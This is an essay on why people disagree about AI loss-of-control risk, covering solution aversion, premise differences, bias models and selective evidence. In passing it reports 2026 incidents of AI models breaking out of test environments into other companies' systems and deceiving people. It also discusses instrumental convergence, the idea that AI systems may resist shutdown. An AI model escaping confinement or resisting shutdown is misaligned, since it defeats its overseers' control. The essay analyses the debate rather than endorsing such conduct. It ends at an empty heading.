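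Opponents of regulation sometimes go from objecting to the cost of a rule to denying the danger. On 21 September Marc Hyden, in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), compared the warnings about AI to the end of the world that the Mayan calendar supposedly predicted for 2012. He called the Sanders bill "industry-killing" and wrote that companies "can and should feel free to self-regulate". Hyden does not call the danger unreal, and he leaves readers to decide whether Trump or the AI industry is telling the truth. But his comparison is weak evidence against the danger, because every past prediction of human extinction must have failed for anyone to be alive to look back on it.

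Trump was blunter. On the day he called the danger a hoax, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense, but a warning is more informative when it is costly to the person giving it. If Trump is right about the cost, that is a reason to take the executives more seriously.

People can oppose regulation because of the harm they think it would do without dismissing the risks of AI. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), the think tank's president, Daniel Castro, calls the ban "a profound mistake" because it would delay medical and scientific progress. He also says that advanced AI raises "real questions". He may be wrong about whether the ban would do more harm than good, but he does not deny the danger of AI on the grounds that a ban would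 be harmful.

On 19 November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objected to punishing people now for "what tomorrow's AI might do". The article also makes a narrower objection that, by the sponsors' own account, some AI already in use has the traits they want to ban, which is a good reason to redraft the bill. The broader objection would apply to any law meant to prevent a first disaster, because until the disaster happens, lawmakers can only point to what might happen. A reasonable person can want strong evidence before a government acts, but not evidence that only the disaster itself could provide.

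Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social impact of AI at Stanford, wrote *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* for Persuasion in July 2026. Its subtitle is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", but many countries have banned human cloning, which nobody is known to have done. Kaplan is more open to evidence than the subtitle suggests. He discusses the OpenAI model that broke out of a test that month and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He is reassured that it "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results", which he takes to show that it had no goals of its own. A future model could show goals of its own long before it killed anyone, so Kaplan isn't asking for evidence that would be impossible to get. He may be asking for the wrong evidence, though, since a system can act against people's intentions, and be very hard to stop, while it pursues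 exactly the task they gave it.

Some opponents treat the motives of people who warn about AI risk as a refutation of the warnings. A critic quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) dismissed AI safety proposals as "a non-solution to a non-problem" and saw behind them a plot by America's financial elite to take over the world. Stauffer (2026) is milder, noting in the 10 September headline of *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings "Coincide With Push for New Regulations". People who believe that AI could kill everyone ask for laws, and so would people who had made up the danger to get laws passed. The coincidence is therefore about equally likely in either case and should hardly change anyone's opinion.

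Sacks combines suspicion of Anthropic and OpenAI with an argument worth considering. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he invited the two companies to stop building superintelligence if they were so worried, but to drop their request for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them. Those may well be inadequate for a danger that could leave nobody alive to sue, but people can assess this policy claim whatever they think of the companies' motives or his.

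### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can fairly object that their opponents treat doubt about AI risk as a defect to be corrected. Yampolskiy's paper compares this doubt to other kinds of scientific scepticism, lists "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords and suggests ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. Someone who thought the sceptics might be right would find it hard to write about them this way.

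Many sceptics have no tie to the industry, as Baum himself said of most of those he discussed, and a good number want more regulation. Kaplan wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published a week before his article on Coxon, Marcus opposes a permanent ban but says that America "certainly" needs an AI agency and may need a pause lasting years. Karpf, another doubter, says in his title that the industry will never rein itself in. Dislike of regulation cannot explain why these people doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, and their politics would, if anything, give them a reason to believe it.

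Doubt about superintelligence is also older than the proposals to regulate it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the ambitions of AI research in 1965. Alexander defends Amodei on the grounds that he worried about AI before he had a company, and the same defence applies to sceptics who had doubts before regulation was proposed.

Some arguments for dismissing AI risk don't depend on a dislike of regulation. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious machine could not decide to attack anybody. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, likened worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", partly because superintelligence would be so unlike existing AI. Ng's argument is weaker now that Amodei cites AI's growing ability to build its own successors as a reason to slow down, but it was not dishonest. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy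 Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport still maintains that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes people in the AI risk community as "well-meaning experts and professionals" but finds their evidence "flimsy". Scientists ordinarily expect the person who predicts something unprecedented to supply the evidence, and people can apply that rule to AI without a political reason.

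People who oppose a remedy do not always deny the problem. Londoño (2026) wrote *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank strongly opposed to a pause. He blames the break-outs at Anthropic and Meta on testers who had left the models connected to the internet by mistake, but he calls OpenAI's a stronger case and says that people should take the potential for loss of control seriously. He is only partly a counterexample, because the responses he wants, better test environments and more powerful AI for cyber-defenders, suit his politics. Solution aversion would therefore give him less reason to deny the danger.

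### How much of the charge holds up

The view fails as a general account of why people doubt AI risk, because too many of the doubters want regulation. It fits much better for a smaller group who oppose nearly every AI law and also call the danger a hoax or a psyop. People in this group often do argue that the risk isn't real because they object to the proposed remedy, which is bad reasoning whether or not they are sincere. Baum's warning that politicians could use honest doubts for political ends also stands, since a politician who wants to block a bill can quote Kaplan or Marcus on extinction and leave out their views on regulation.

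It is much harder to show that dislike of regulation produced the disbelief, even in that smaller group. Sacks already accepts product liability and a voluntary slowdown as remedies, yet he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." He may doubt the danger regardless of the proposed remedy, or he may expect any concession to help the people who want an approval process for new models. His public statements fit both explanations. An experiment that changed only the remedy could help distinguish them.

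## The view that most of the disagreement is honest

People can reach opposite conclusions about AI risk without motivated reasoning if they start from different premises. An engineer who believes that designers decide how an AI system behaves will find loss of control far-fetched. A colleague who believes that important parts of its behaviour emerge unplanned may find it likely, even if both reason carefully. If most of the debate is like this, it is more useful to ask what evidence would bear on the disputed premise than to ask what each person stands to gain.

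### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for such premises in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests usually talk for two or three hours. Amodei, Andreessen and Yampolskiy have all been on it.

Language models did most of the reading. Two of them, working separately, summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke the summary into "reasoning chains", each made up of a conclusion and its premises. Another model compared the two versions and settled on a final one. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. Yann LeCun, for example, said that people can control AI's behaviour through design and that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements.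 The models added the premise that AI safety will develop in a similar way.

Truong and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones and had the models find the point where each pair first diverged.

| Type of premise | Share of first disagreements | Share expected from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 37% | 28% |
| Forecasts | 27% | 15% |
| Current facts | 19% | 38% |
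| Definitions | 17% | 4% |
| Values | 1% | 15% |

When they grouped the disagreements about causes, they kept finding the same split. Some guests see AI as something people design, so harm comes from misuse or bad engineering, and better engineering can prevent it. Others see it as emerging with properties its makers cannot anticipate, so a system more intelligent than people would escape their control no matter how well they had planned.

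Hardly anyone publicly defends human extinction, which helps explain the near absence of moral disagreement. Values probably matter more when people argue about laws, but the comparison covered only arguments about risk.

The percentages are also rough. Each conclusion counts in many pairs, so a few talkative guests can have a large influence. Two doctoral students checked 109 of the chains, and at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of them. The episodes end in April 2025, well before AI models broke out of their test environments.

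The bigger difficulty is that biased guests would probably talk in much the same way, because a claim about causes sounds much more respectable than "I can't stand regulators", even to the person making it. Truong and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They assume that speakers are trying to be coherent, but they don't assume sincerity or discuss how speakers arrived at their premises.

One of their side results was that technology executives expressed pessimistic views about AI somewhat less often than academics did, though the difference was only marginally significant. If pessimism were mainly a sales technique, one would expect the executives to be more pessimistic.

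### Different views of history

LeCun's comparison with jet engines is a claim about how technology tends to develop. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, trace much of the dispute to claims like this. They ask why people disagree about whether AI will transform society at all, and set aside whether it will do good or harm.

They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think it is inevitable, and weak ones think it is only likely. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast the distant future but expect slower progress, while strong sceptics think nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead.

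Fisher and Severini argue that anyone with a view on AI risk has to answer, at least tacitly, three questions that science cannot settle. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it. The second is how far ahead it is sensible to predict. The third is whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall, which depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up.

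The long quarrel between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis shows that shared data may do little to settle a disagreement. Kurzweil, an inventor who expects humans to merge with AI in the 2040s, accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. But he thinks each technology builds on the last, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis, who studies growth curves, thinks progress as a whole will level off too, although his own research supplied much of Kurzweil's data.

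The mathematics makes their disagreement easier to understand. Suppose a quantity x starts growing at a rate r. On an exponential curve it keeps growing at r. On an S-curve with a ceiling K, its growth rate is

r × (1 − x/K)

When x has reached 5% of the ceiling, it is still growing at 95% of the exponential rate. With noisy data the two curves would look the same, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and both men should roughly keep their priors. Later data can settle the matter, sometimes against the sceptic. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

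They think the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, and that the strong form of the position rests on "a sort of faith in technology". That seems a fair criticism of Kurzweil, who traces his law of progress back to the Big Bang. It is less fair to someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI, because that view only requires progress to be fast enough for long enough, not exponential for ever.

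### What experts have not read

People may also disagree because some have never come across the other side's main arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

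Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the same people knew little of the research on those risks. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. A system that schedules trains and a system that designs drugs have nothing in common, but neither can do its job once somebody has switched it off, and both could do it better with more computing power. A capable system might therefore resist being switched off without having any fear of death. Only 21% of the experts knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it and no more. (The paper's summary says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which makes the experts sound more ignorant than they were.)

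Unfamiliarity could explain some of the doubt. Someone who has never heard the argument that an AI's off switch could fail has little reason to believe it. Among experts who knew a good deal about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other experts.

But the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms because they work in the field. Most of them had been fellows of the Cambridge programme that supported the survey. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

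It is also unclear what causes what. Experts who find the idea of rogue AI silly are unlikely to read much about it. Knowing the term does not seem necessary for accepting the idea, since 51% of the experts expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge. Field had the experts read a short passage, which in most cases warned about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

A sceptic could turn the same argument against the most concerned experts, who knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. Ignorance also can't explain the doubts of people such as LeCun, who have argued with the AI safety community for years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggest that reading may also fail to help because it is hard to understand one worldview from inside another.

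One result in the survey could reflect wishful thinking, though it also has an innocent explanation. Experts who wanted developers to "soon" build AI that outperforms humans gave an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale to the statement that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Those who never wanted anyone to build it gave 1.8. Whether an off switch will work doesn't depend on when anybody wants AI, but people who believe it will work have a good reason to want AI sooner.

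### Belief and policy compared

If people's views on regulation determined their beliefs about the danger, nearly everyone would either be worried and favour strong rules or be unworried and oppose them.

Many people fit this pattern. Chris Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, points to AI agents that broke out of supposedly secure environments. He used to run the job site Indeed and is now on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. At the other extreme, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismiss such concerns as overblown or self-serving and want as little regulation as possible.

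Others don't fit this pattern. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wants effective regulation and thinks that talk of AI as a mind about to escape gets in its way. Amodei fears that AI could escape human control, but according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), he would have America slow down only as much as it could without letting China catch up.

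| | For strong regulation | Against it, or puts the race with China first |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks loss of control a serious danger** | Hyams: America and China should make safety "a shared priority, not a race for dominance". Sanders: ban superintelligence. | Amodei: "pace the frontier", but keep ahead of China. Londoño: take loss of control seriously, but don't pause. |
| **Doubts it** | Karpf: would favour "robust regulatory frameworks" under a competent government. Bode: "our public interest regulators no longer function". Sinha: rejects the "panic over rogue synthetic minds". | Trump: AI takeover is a "HOAX", and "Whoever wins AI wins". Andreessen: the pessimists are "naive ideologues" or opportunists. |

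The sceptics who want regulation are easy to understand given their other beliefs. Bode calls the claim that software will wipe out humanity "completely unsubstantiated", but he expects criminals to use AI to attack power grids or develop biological weapons, so he still sees plenty for a regulator to do. Karpf's policy changes with his opinion of the government, without any change in his opinion of superintelligence. He says he would have pressed for regulation under a President Harris, but he expects nothing sensible from the Trump administration, so for now he hopes to slow the industry by fighting the construction of data centres.

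The people who are worried but put the race with China first fit their cell less neatly. Amodei also wants outside evaluators inside the labs, and Londoño takes the danger seriously without saying that it is large. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction in Amodei's position, asking why America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other advantage. Amodei could answer that a lead would give time for safety work, but that answer depends on another premise. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, would like to avoid the choice between safety and the race by making China "properly scared" too.

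Some politicians can't be placed in either row. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. He could have given this reason whether he thought the danger was large or small.

We can't tell from a handful of prominent people how common each combination is, because all four combinations would include somebody even if belief and policy were strongly correlated. The exceptions do rule out the simplest version of the charge, that anyone's view of regulation is enough to predict what they think about the danger. But these people may still be biased. A critic who despises the technology industry may enjoy thinking that its grandest claims are nonsense, and would still want to regulate it.

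### A position outside both camps

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations allow, so they don't belong in any of the four cells. They regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, as one defence among many. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also have mixed views on rules. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to bans on AI legal advice and to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, optimists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases, and doubters reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how regulators could speed up drug testing.

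They also observe that some of the industry's harshest critics share the belief of many AI chief executives that superintelligence will overcome every bottleneck, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. This supports the honest-disagreement view, because these executives and critics want very different things, so their wishes can hardly be the only reason they share this belief.

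Neither camp has welcomed the position. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) rejects it from the sceptical side, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also from 2026, rejects it as dangerously complacent.

### Premises chosen for comfort

One objection to this view is that people can choose a premise because it is comfortable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay is still popular "primarily because people would like it to be true, myself included". Kagan-Kans (2026) says in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has "convinced itself" that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. Worry can also be comfortable for people who have built a career on it or who already disliked technology companies.

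Fisher and Severini recall that Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". A low mood isn't a wish for any particular conclusion, so its influence would not be motivated reasoning, but it isn't evidence about AI either.

The premises that matter most are also the hardest to check. Truong and colleagues think that experiments could settle a few of the disputed questions and narrow others, but could do little to resolve whether the danger comes from advanced AI itself or from the people who use it. It is easiest for people to believe what they want to believe on a question like that.

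One way to detect a comfortable premise is to see whether its holder applies it elsewhere. Truong and colleagues conclude that the arguments over extinction and over jobs both come down to how far people can foresee and control the effects of their actions. Someone who says that regulators can never foresee the effects of a law, but that engineers can foresee what a superintelligence will do, should explain the difference. There might be a good explanation, such as that engineers can test a product before releasing it. Someone who thinks that the best engineers in the world can't control AI, but that a new federal agency could control the engineers, should explain that difference too.

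Another sign would be someone changing a premise when their interests have changed but the evidence has not, for instance if an engineer began to put more trust in good design soon after joining a start-up.

It would also help if people said in advance what would change their minds. Kapoor and colleagues come close to this. They doubt that AI agents can yet do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, Kapoor and colleagues should take the prospect of rapid AI self-improvement more seriously. If they instead decided that writing good papers had never been the real bottleneck, critics would have some reason to suspect that they would keep their conclusion whatever the test showed.

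## The view that both camps select their evidence

Two people who reason equally well can still disagree about AI if they have seen different evidence. Nobody can read everything, so what people see depends on their habits, friends, employers and newspapers. Some who hold this view blame psychology and argue that many small biases add up to a large one. Others blame institutions, which can give people a lopsided sample of the evidence even when everybody is careful and sincere. Either process could affect both people who fear losing control of AI and people who doubt this will happen.

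### How small biases might add up

Seth Herd makes the psychological case for this view in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), a post on a forum that many AI safety researchers read. He studied the brain basis of bias for an American intelligence research programme before he turned to AI alignment. Herd thinks reward shapes people's conclusions much as it shapes their other habits. Being right is usually rewarding, but so is agreeing with people one admires. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts can trust their intuition only where events follow stable patterns and the experts get plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Chess players have all of this, but people who forecast the effects of superhuman AI have almost none, so Herd expects their wishes to influence their conclusions more.

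The way a person sets up a question can introduce bias before they look at any evidence. Herd compares two essays from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a disaster, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Nate Soares listed things that would all have to go right for humanity to avoid disaster, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Someone with no strong opinions might give every item on such a list a 60% chance. Six of those multiply to about 5%, which would be the chance of disaster on a list like Carlsmith's but the chance of avoiding it on a six-item list like Soares's.

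Herd then tries to estimate the total effect of bias. He treats each bias as a factor by which people overstate the odds of whatever they are inclined to believe. He assigns one factor each to framing the question, choosing evidence, judging it and remembering it, then counts all four again for the people whose opinions a person trusts, because they have filtered the evidence too. The table lists the factor for trusted people second where it differs from the person's own.

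| Kind of thinker | Framing | Choosing | Judging | Remembering | All eight multiplied | After a discount | Belief that should be 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful about what they read | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical | 1.25 | 1.9, then 2 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86% |
| In an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5, then 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 63.5 | 44.7 | 97% |

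The discount allows for biases that push in different directions. Herd removes 30% of the amount by which the product exceeds 1, so for the typical thinker

1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) = 6.6

Someone whose evidence should leave them at even odds therefore ends up at 6.6 to 1, or about 87% (Herd rounds down). An equally typical person who leans the other way would end up at about 13% on the same evidence.

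Herd says repeatedly that his numbers are rough. The 1.9 comes from a review of experiments in which people chose what to read, and the 1.12 from studies in which people rated agreeable evidence about 8% to 16% more highly. But he calls the framing factor a "pure wild guess", and because he found few good studies of the social factors, he assumes they are about as large as the individual ones. Without the social half, the typical thinker would end up at 70%.

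Treating the 1.9 as a factor in the odds is also doubtful. Reading twice as many articles for one's own side does not necessarily double the odds, because the effect depends on how many articles there are and how strong they are. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, reading two for and one against multiplies the odds by 1.1, while reading twenty for and ten against multiplies them by 2.6. Herd's total could therefore be too low or too high. The comparison between his four kinds of thinker is more useful than any single figure. In his model, people who are careful about what they read differ from typical thinkers only in how fairly they and those they trust choose evidence, and this difference lowers the figure from 86% to 69%.

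Some readers objected that the post seemed to tell everyone to be less confident, when some people should be more confident. Two commenters said they had learned they were underconfident from calibration exercises, which compare how sure people are with how often they are right. Another argued that someone who has already found a hundred arguments against their position unconvincing can reasonably give less weight to the next one. Commenters also debated whether a person who understands every side's arguments can be confident when experts disagree. Herd accepts that this happens, but thinks people claim it much more often than it is true.

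### How honest people end up with a lopsided sample

In a hypothetical case, researchers run twenty sound tests of AI systems. Ten have worrying results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten have reassuring results, each with a ratio of one half. The results cancel out, so Ben, who starts at 50%, should stay there. But the newsletter Ben reads covers eight of the worrying tests and four of the reassuring ones. Every article is accurate and Ben weighs each one correctly, yet he ends up with odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A reader whose newsletter covers four of the worrying tests and eight of the reassuring ones ends up at 6%.

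Ben could correct for this if he knew how the newsletter chose its stories. He and the other reader should also come to agree if they swapped newsletters. If Herd's biases were the main problem, each would instead find fault with whatever was new to them.

Funders influence what evidence gets collected by choosing which research to pay for. A philanthropist who fears losing control of AI will pay researchers to look for deception in AI models, and a company will pay for research that makes its products more useful. Both may get honest findings, but about different things.

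An old dispute over nuclear waste suggests how far selecting evidence can go. According to *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004), the US Department of Energy wanted to bury waste inside Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which would be safe only if little water seeped through the rock. Early field studies put the flow at 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later department-sponsored research lowered the estimate to between 0.1 and 1, where it stayed for over a decade. Under political pressure, the department then dug a tunnel to sample the rock directly. Water 300 metres down contained traces of nuclear weapons tests, so it had got there in less than 50 years, and outside experts raised the range to between 1 and 30 millimetres. Attempts to repeat the water analysis gave inconsistent results. Sarewitz quotes a historian of the episode who thinks the department's scientists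 had little incentive to question a low figure, and probably didn't notice that this affected them.

Funding can also reward people for both building a technology and warning about it. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, sees a precedent for the AI warnings in Benjamin Wilson's new history of the Cold War. Wilson argues that experts gained money and power both by advising the government on weapons and by campaigning for arms control.

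Political money affects which politicians get heard. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that the AI industry's super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending for The Intercept. According to a summary of that analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or OpenAI's investors and routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. This makes it harder for voters to know who is paying for a message and to discount it accordingly.

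Leading the Future and another network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost in June. The spending might deter other politicians from raising AI as an issue, whatever they privately think of the danger. But Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November.

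A team that studies whether AI models deceive people will hire few sceptics even if it turns none away, because few will apply. AI companies may also lose their most worried employees, as when Coxon left Anthropic, leaving a staff that is less worried on average than the people who joined.

According to Karpf, the Rationalists' careers, personal fortunes and "romantic attachments" are all tied to the same community. Someone who stopped believing in the danger might therefore put all three at risk. Karpf also predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. If members can count on this, they give up less by resigning in alarm than it seems, and their resignations are weaker evidence. Karpf was guessing about Coxon, though, and he dislikes the community he describes.

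People also censor themselves to keep the approval of those around them. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who writes for Tech Policy Press, says that people who raise doubts in AI policy meetings apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. He thinks the apology makes them more credible, and that anyone who asks the meeting to accept that human-level AI is implausible may seem unhelpful, or "political". This is one sceptic's impression, but if it is accurate, people at such meetings will underestimate how many of their colleagues have doubts. There can also be pressure in the other direction. Kagan-Kans says that the accepted attitude to AI on the American left is mockery. Someone there who found the latest models impressive might therefore keep quiet.

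Agreement inside a group can then look like evidence. Suppose five colleagues have read about the same finding, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. If each of them treats the other four's opinions as four further findings, each will multiply their odds by 243 (3 multiplied by itself five times) instead of 3. Herd suggests that people give two estimates, one based on their own reading and one that allows for what others think, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice.

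What audiences want to hear also matters. Salvaggio believes that warnings of extinction have persuaded lawmakers and journalists more than sceptics' arguments have, because decades of science fiction prepared people for such warnings. Voters may prefer other messages. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which 32% of American voters agreed and 31% disagreed with Andreessen's view that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. The statements with the highest net agreement were populist ones about AI harming working people and enriching an elite. A writer who wants a large audience therefore has a reason to choose stories about jobs and billionaires, regardless of the evidence on loss of control.

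### Choosing which danger to mention first

Campaigners can now test which messages an audience responds to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. One reason they give is that people avoid thinking about death.

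Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) goes further and recommends an order for campaigners' points. In July and August 2026, the research firm ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to register their reactions to a script as they listened. It advises campaigners to begin with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, go on to future catastrophes, and finish with the regulations they want.

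In July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, more was known about the Hugging Face incident, and Engagious cited that instead. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but it also made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole effect.

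This is strategic communication, and we can't infer from it whether the campaigners' own beliefs are biased. Replacing famous names with an event people can check arguably made the script more honest and more persuasive. But Engagious chose the material for its effect on listeners. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber because users didn't feel dumber, which has little to do with whether the claim is true. The incident also looks different depending on which details a speaker picks. Engagious stresses that the model escaped and deceived people, while Kaplan, in his article for Persuasion, stresses that it finished its task and reported the results.

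Engagious also tested an optimistic script and found its arguments weak. Participants did not believe its promises of miraculous gains in health and food production. The report favours safety rules and gives no sign that optimists wrote the script, so the result is poor evidence of how persuasive their best case would be.

In the July groups, people supported all six proposed interventions, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that is typical, many voters would support AI regulation without hearing the argument about loss of control, and campaigners who make that argument may do so because they believe it.

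### Tobacco and climate change

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes people who selected evidence on purpose. When research in the 1950s linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies paid for real research into other causes of disease and publicised whatever made the link look uncertain. A few eminent physicists later helped cast doubt on the evidence about acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that these physicists were motivated less by money than by a belief, formed in the Cold War, that regulation was a step towards socialism.

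Baum's forecast about AI started from this history, parts of which resemble the AI debate. Demeritt (2006) describes a speech in which Senator James Inhofe called climate change a hoax and also promised to rely on "sound science". Asking for better evidence sounds responsible, so a politician can use the request to delay a law indefinitely. Both camps in the AI debate can also use the tobacco companies' method, because anyone with money can pay for accurate research that is likely to support one side.

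The comparison with the climate debate does not hold for expert opinion. RealClimate, a website on which climate scientists write, could say that only a handful of researchers disputed human influence on the climate, and that giving them equal time was like giving it to the Flat Earth Society. Nobody can say this about loss of control of AI. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a policy article, counts it among the risks for which there is only partial evidence, and says that experts make very different predictions as a result. A journalist who quotes both camps on AI is therefore reporting a real disagreement, and calling the sceptics merchants of doubt assumes that the question is settled.

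### When more research feeds the dispute

Sarewitz argues that on a complex subject, scientists produce so many facts that people with opposite values can each assemble a respectable case. He calls this an "excess of objectivity" and says it can make a dispute worse even when nobody is manufacturing doubt.

Sarewitz thinks academic disciplines contribute to the selective use of evidence. In 2001 two ecologists, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, attacked their laboratory methods and called the paper worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plants in the wild, also saw flaws but found half of the paper well supported. Each applied the standards of their own field. Sarewitz concludes that a discipline can act like a conflict of interest that nobody can escape.

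AI has a similar split between engineers who make models reliable and security researchers who try to break them. The two groups will collect different facts about the same system, and both may be right. Sarewitz also expects experts to express less certainty as the stakes rise, because more people then examine their claims. In 1985, seismologists gave a 95% chance of an earthquake by 1993 near Parkfield, a thinly populated part of California. The earthquake had not happened by the end of 2003, and Sarewitz doubts that the seismologists would have been so sure about San Francisco.

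He proposes arguing openly about values before asking science for help. He points to the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days and most people accepted the result, although a later newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted. This lesson doesn't carry over well to AI, because a court ruling can make someone president but can't make an AI system controllable. Truong and colleagues also found that arguments about extinction hardly ever diverged first over values, so discussing values would leave most of that disagreement unresolved, though it might help with disagreements about regulation.

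More research can also increase uncertainty for good reason. At Yucca Mountain, scientists were confident of a narrow range that was probably wrong until the tunnel gave them reason to doubt it. Researchers can repeat tests on an AI model far more easily than they can dig through a mountain, but tests on today's models may reveal little about much more capable ones.

### Advocacy presented as science

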